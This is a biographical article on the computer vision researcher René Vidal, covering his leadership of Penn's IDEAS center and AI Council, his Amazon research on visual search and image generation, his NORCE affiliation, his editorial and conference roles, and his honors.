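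IDEAS has a more practical purpose than MINDS had. Penn Engineering's *Engineering Physical Intelligence* lists its main areas as scientific discovery, trustworthy autonomous systems, and AI in neuroscience and health. The center recruits faculty and postdoctoral researchers, and according to Penn Engineering's *Data Science*, it also connects data science activities across all of Penn's schools. The center and Vidal's office are in Amy Gutmann Hall. Penn AI's *Past Events* includes a symposium on generative AI that IDEAS held on April 30, 2026.

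The clearest example of its work is AI x Science, a fellowship for postdoctoral researchers that Vidal and Jain created. Jain co-directs the Data Driven Discovery Initiative in Penn's School of Arts and Sciences. The initiative had run its own data science fellowship since 2021, and the new program added engineers. The initiative's *Welcome 2024-2025 Penn AI x Science Postdoctoral Fellows!* names 11 people in the first group, whose subjects included linguistic diversity, chemistry, memory and the reliability of machine learning. By 2025 the combined program had more than 20 participants, some from the medical school.

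Postdoctoral researchers usually work for one professor for two or three years and may meet few people outside their specialty. AI x Science fellows have two mentors, a small stipend and some research money, and meet every week over lunch. At some lunches a professor speaks, and at others the fellows explain their work to technically trained people from different fields. The organizers hope a new application in one field will prompt better AI methods, which other fields can then use.

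Vidal explained the program to Penn Today in 2025, saying that academic researchers did much of the work on AI from the 1950s to around the early 2010s, but that industry had been driving the field in the last few years. He thought universities should look for areas where they could have a large effect before industry took an interest, rather than compete with companies for the latest systems. In most industrial uses of AI, he said, companies have to concentrate on research that could lead to products or profits in the foreseeable future, and using AI purely for discovery is "not necessarily a business proposition." He and Jain acknowledged that companies had hired away some of the best people in the field.

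He also described a possible "data science hub" that would help researchers such as a biologist with a great deal of data and no knowledge of machine learning. Postdoctoral researchers at the hub could spend perhaps 20 percent of their time on such projects and the rest on their own research. He and Jain also wanted to recruit AI specialists specifically to start collaborations between fields, which they said would take significant resources.

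### The Penn AI Council

Vidal's other administrative role at Penn covers the whole university. In September 2023, a group of faculty began meeting informally to discuss what Penn needed for research in data science and AI. They soon started work on a website to show what researchers in different schools were doing. The group became an official council in the summer of 2024, and the University of Pennsylvania's *Introducing the Penn AI Council* (2024) announced it on October 22.

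Besides Vidal and Jain, the first members were Marylyn Ritchie of the medical school, Eric Bradlow of Wharton and the social scientist Duncan Watts. The Office of the Vice Provost for Research set up the council, which reports to the Provost's Council on Research, according to the University of Pennsylvania's *Provost’s Office Announces Penn AI Council*. Its tasks were to advise the university's leaders, help researchers in different schools work together and support people new to the field. Penn Today's *Introducing the Penn AI Council* adds that the council would lead the planning and implementation of a high-performance computing center for the whole campus.

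Vidal and Jain now co-chair the council. Penn AI's *AI Council* gives the number of members as six but lists five. Ritchie is no longer listed, and the philosopher Karen Detlefsen has joined. A separate advisory committee has faculty from other parts of the university, including law, nursing, design, education, and dental and veterinary medicine.

The council's members also represent Penn's AI work in public. Vidal was on the panel at the official launch of the wider Penn AI Initiative, according to the University of Pennsylvania's *A New Chapter in AI at Penn*. *Weekly Media Update* (2025), a Penn newsletter, lists him among the speakers at the first Penn AI Symposium, on October 10 and 11, 2025.

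The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, a German research center, billed Vidal as co-chair of Penn AI and director of IDEAS for a talk on his research into interpretable models. The talk covered information pursuit and Parsimonious Concept Engineering, a method that removes selected patterns of activity inside a language model to reduce false statements and biased language. Vidal presented this research as a step toward AI systems that are "powerful, faithful, and aligned with human values."

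In February 2026, The Daily Pennsylvanian (2026), Penn's student newspaper, asked professors how they were handling AI in their classrooms. Vidal told the paper that the council was meant to develop a strategy for coordinating AI activities across the university. It tries to get schools, faculty, donors and alumni to agree on "a small set of talking points" about where Penn should invest. These can guide which professors Penn recruits and which research areas it helps to win grants. He said the council does not "impose rules on anyone" or make specific recommendations to faculty or students.

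His account is plainer than the provost's announcement, which refers to strategic input and catalyzing new initiatives, and it puts more emphasis on money and hiring. The limit he described matters in the classroom. Penn's general AI policy dates from November 2023, before the council became official, and under it, students must follow the standards set for each course. Instructors therefore largely decide whether students may use AI for an assignment.

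## Amazon, editorial work and honors

Vidal has worked for Amazon since July 2020, first while at Johns Hopkins and then while at Penn. He is an Amazon Scholar, a role for academics who work for the company, often part-time, while keeping their university jobs. He also holds a research title at a Norwegian institute, and he has edited journals and helped run conferences for much of his career.

### Shopping with a phone camera

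Vidal joined Amazon's Visual Search and Augmented Reality group, which worked on shopping with a phone camera. Visual search finds products that match a picture, and augmented reality adds virtual objects to the camera's view, such as a sofa in the customer's living room. Vidal told Amazon Science that he focused on furniture and room decoration. He felt closer to Amazon than to other large companies using AI because it affected his daily life. He said the chance to have a worldwide effect with his kind of research was "a big attraction."

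Furniture is also the subject of a paper he wrote with three Amazon scientists and Aditya Chattopadhyay, the doctoral student who led much of the work on information pursuit and was then an intern at the company. In *Learning Graph Variational Autoencoders With Constraints and Structured Priors*, Chattopadhyay, Zhang and colleagues (2023) built a model that furnishes an empty room. The user supplies the room type, the positions of the walls, windows and doors, and the number of items, and the model generates a category, shape, size, position and orientation for each item.

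The model is a variational autoencoder, which has two halves. During training, the encoder compresses each piece of furniture in an existing design into a list of numbers, its code, and the decoder tries to rebuild the furniture from the codes and the empty room. To furnish a new room, the model draws random codes and decodes them. The usual approach draws each code independently, and in the team's comparisons this produced furniture that overlapped. The new model makes each code depend on the earlier ones:

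zᵢ = A₁z₁ + A₂z₂ + ⋯ + Aᵢ₋₁zᵢ₋₁ + noise

Here zᵢ is the code of the i-th item, and a network computes the matrices A from the room's layout. The code for a table can therefore influence the codes for the chairs. The formula requires the items to be in some order, but furniture has no natural order, so during training the algorithm searches for the order that fits best. An exact search is intractable, so it uses a fast approximation.

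Chattopadhyay and colleagues used a public dataset of about 14,000 furnished rooms. To measure realism, they trained a separate network to tell these rooms from generated ones. The network would be right half the time if the imitations were perfect. The new model's rooms were more convincing than those of its direct predecessors but still fairly easy to recognize. The network was right 78 to 88 percent of the time against the new model, depending on the type of room, and 90 to 94 percent against the version with independent codes. ATISS, a rival model that adds furniture one item at a time, produced bedrooms, living rooms and dining rooms that were harder to detect than the new model's, but its libraries were not.

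The codes also have a use that ATISS does not offer. A shop could keep a database of rooms furnished by interior designers, find the design whose codes best suit a customer's floor plan, and adapt it to fit. The researchers demonstrated this using their training rooms as the database.

### Later work at Amazon

Vidal's work for the company has since moved beyond furniture. He was still in the same group when *ProVLA* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) addressed searches for clothes and shoes. The system takes a photograph and a written request for a change, such as black instead of white. On a benchmark of roughly 200,000 fashion images, it placed a product with the right attributes among the first ten results 53.7 percent of the time, compared with 51.1 percent for the best earlier method. It placed such a product first less often, at 21.7 percent compared with 23.3 percent.

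By February 2026, Vidal was affiliated with Amazon Core Search and working on image generation. *ImageRAGTurbo* (Qiu, Ramshankar and colleagues, 2026) deals with diffusion models, which turn random noise into a picture, typically in 25 to 50 steps. Faster versions need only one to four steps but sometimes leave out things the user asked for, such as the boat in a request for a boat with a lighthouse behind it. To fix this, the team retrieved captioned images similar to the request and fed information from them into the model's deepest layer.

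Blending in this information at a fixed strength barely raised the score for how well the pictures matched the requests, from 0.779 to 0.781. Trying nine strengths for every request and keeping the best raised it to 0.816, higher than the score of a standard 50-step model. Such a search would cancel the gain in speed, so Qiu and colleagues trained a small extra network to do the blending. They also considered sparse coding, which picks a few useful items from a large dictionary, but judged it too slow. Their example, a language-model method with a dictionary of about 40,000 directions, appears to be Vidal's Parsimonious Concept Engineering.

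Amazon may have reorganized or renamed Vidal's team rather than moved him to a very different one, since two of his 2026 co-authors, Arnau Ramisa and Amit Kumar K C, had earlier worked on an Amazon visual search system for fashion and home goods. CSAuthors, a publication database, also lists several works by Vidal from 2024 and 2025 on generative models in recommender systems, the software that suggests products to customers, which is also close to Amazon's business.

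### NORCE

Vidal is also an Affiliated Chief Scientist at NORCE, the Norwegian Research Centre. EOSC's *NORCE Research AS* describes NORCE as an independent institute whose fields include climate, energy, technology and health. He has held a chief scientist title there since at least about 2021, but his biographies do not describe his duties.

The title of Chief Scientist is probably a senior research grade, not a position in charge of all the institute's science. Johannsen, in *Klaus Johannsen*, gives his title as Chief Scientist at NORCE in Bergen, where he applies AI to problems such as climate modeling. An evaluation document in the database of DFØ, a Norwegian government agency, lists "one chief scientist" among the research staff of NORCE's health and social sciences division, separately from the division's managers. "Affiliated" in Vidal's title suggests that he contributes from outside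 while others run the research groups.

### Journals and conferences

A journal's editor in chief is responsible for what it publishes. Associate editors in chief share the work, often by assigning each submission to an associate editor who knows the subject. The associate editor chooses reviewers, weighs their reports and recommends whether to accept the paper, ask for changes or reject it. Guest editors do much the same for a single special issue.

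Conferences matter as much as journals in computer vision, because the main ones review full papers and reject most of them. The program chairs recruit the area chairs, set the rules for reviewing, settle difficult cases and approve the final list of papers. Each area chair handles a batch of submissions, much as an associate editor does. Program chairs influence what the field reads that year, although they judge few of the papers in detail.

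Vidal has been associate editor in chief of two journals, *IEEE Transactions on Pattern Analysis and Machine Intelligence* (TPAMI) and *Computer Vision and Image Understanding*. TPAMI is among the leading journals in the field, and *Interpretable by Design* appeared there in June 2023. The dates of both posts are uncertain. An older biography on the University of Pennsylvania page for his former laboratory, with entries up to 2017, lists him as associate editor in chief only of *Computer Vision and Image Understanding*. IEEE Computer Society's *Rene Vidal*, a profile for an award he won in 2021, lists both posts, so he probably took on the TPAMI post between 2017 and 2021.

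Vidal is no longer an associate editor in chief. NC State University's *Engineering Faithful and Interpretable AI Systems*, an announcement of a talk he gave after becoming co-chair of Penn AI, describes him as a former one. A biography at ICLR, a machine learning conference, lists the post as current, but it also places him at Johns Hopkins, so it is out of date.

The IEEE Computer Society also lists him as an associate editor of both journals, as well as the *Journal of Mathematical Imaging and Vision*, *Medical Image Analysis* and the *SIAM Journal on Imaging Sciences*. He was a guest editor for publications including the *International Journal of Computer Vision* and *IEEE Signal Processing Magazine*. He co-wrote introductions to special issues on robust subspace learning in 2018 and the mathematics of deep learning in 2020, reflecting the change in his research.

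His conference posts date mostly from his years at Johns Hopkins:

| Role | Conference | Years |
|---|---|---|
| Program chair | Pacific-Rim Symposium on Image and Video Technology (PSIVT) | 2007 |
| Program chair | Workshop on Motion and Video Computing (WMVC) | 2009 |
| Program chair | Conference on Computer Vision and Pattern Recognition (CVPR) | 2014 |
| Program chair | International Conference on Computer Vision (ICCV) | 2015 |
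| Area chair | CVPR | 2005, 2013, 2017 |
| Area chair | ICCV | 2007, 2011, 2013, 2017 |
| Area chair | MICCAI (medical imaging) | 2013, 2014 |
| Area chair | NIPS, now NeurIPS (machine learning) | 2015 |
| Area chair | AAAI (artificial intelligence) | 2016 |

CVPR and ICCV are the most important of these for his field. The 2015 ICCV took place in Santiago, Chile, where he had studied as an undergraduate. He later co-wrote the introduction to a journal issue of the conference's best papers.

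Vidal Lab lists Amazon and NORCE as his current posts outside the university and mentions no journal or conference role. His known editorial posts therefore seem to have ended, although biographies often omit such work and area chairs serve for only one conference at a time.

### Honors

Vidal's first awards were for his studies. His engineering school in Chile named him its best graduating student in 1997, and the Institute of Engineers of Chile gave him its Marcos Orrego Puelma Award a year later. His main honors since then are:

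| Year | Honor | Awarding body | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 | Eli Jury Award | University of California, Berkeley | Outstanding achievement in systems, communications, control or signal processing |
| 2004 | Sakrison Memorial Prize | University of California, Berkeley | "completing an exceptionally documented piece of research" |
| 2005 | CAREER Award | National Science Foundation (NSF) | – |
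| 2009 | Sloan Research Fellowship | Alfred P. Sloan Foundation | – |
| 2009 | Young Investigator Award | Office of Naval Research (ONR) | – |
| 2012 | J.K. Aggarwal Prize | International Association for Pattern Recognition (IAPR) | Contributions to GPCA and subspace clustering |
| 2014 | Fellow | Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) | "contributions to subspace clustering and motion segmentation in computer vision" |
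| 2016 | Fellow | IAPR | – |
| 2017 | Jean D'Alembert fellowship | Paris-Saclay University | – |
| By about 2021 | Fellow | American Institute for Medical and Biological Engineering (AIMBE) | – |
| 2021 | Edward J. McCluskey Technical Achievement Award | IEEE Computer Society | Pioneering contributions to subspace clustering and GPCA, with applications in computer vision and pattern recognition |
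| 2022 | Fellow | Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) | Same wording as the IEEE fellowship |

Sources disagree on two of these dates. The IEEE Control Systems Society dates the CAREER Award to 2004, while his former laboratory's page and the IEEE Computer Society both give 2005. The later year has better support, but both could refer to the same grant, since NSF usually collects CAREER proposals in the summer and starts many of the grants the following year. The IEEE Computer Society also dates the D'Alembert fellowship to 2018. An academic year that began in 2017 would explain the difference.

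The CAREER, Sloan and ONR awards support researchers early in their careers, so they recognize promise as well as past results. Society fellowships come later and depend on the judgment of peers. According to Amazon Science's *Recent honors and awards for Amazon scientists*, the ACM reserves its fellowships for the top 1 percent of its nearly 100,000 members. Other members nominate the candidates, and a committee chooses among them.

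Vidal has also shared several prizes for individual papers. The best documented is a 2012 award in medical robotics and computer-assisted interventions, shared with Benjamín Béjar and Luca Zappella, his collaborators on robotic surgery. His former laboratory's page describes his 2004 prize with Yi Ma as an honorable mention and his 2011 prize as a finalist placing, so the IEEE Computer Society's count of seven best paper awards between 2004 and 2015 is too high.

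Vidal received four honors partly for his work on subspace clustering: the Aggarwal Prize, the McCluskey Award, and the IEEE and ACM fellowships. No known award citation mentions interpretability or deep learning. This is weak evidence of how other researchers value his newer work, because such honors tend to come late. The McCluskey Award is for research from the previous 10 to 15 years, and GPCA was slightly older than that when he received the award in 2021. *Interpretable by Design* came out only in 2022, the year of his ACM fellowship.

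The McCluskey citation mentions GPCA but not sparse subspace clustering, though Vidal told Amazon Science that the award recognized both. He credited his former students Ehsan Elhamifar and Chong You for the sparse methods and mentioned the community of researchers that had gradually formed around the subject. Rama Chellappa, a computer vision researcher and colleague at Johns Hopkins, nominated him.

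The ACM fellowship is Vidal's latest honor with a known date, and there is no sign of a major honor in 2025 or 2026. The Vidal Lab page, which includes news from 2025, lists no newer prize or fellowship, and the biography at NC State University lists the same honors.
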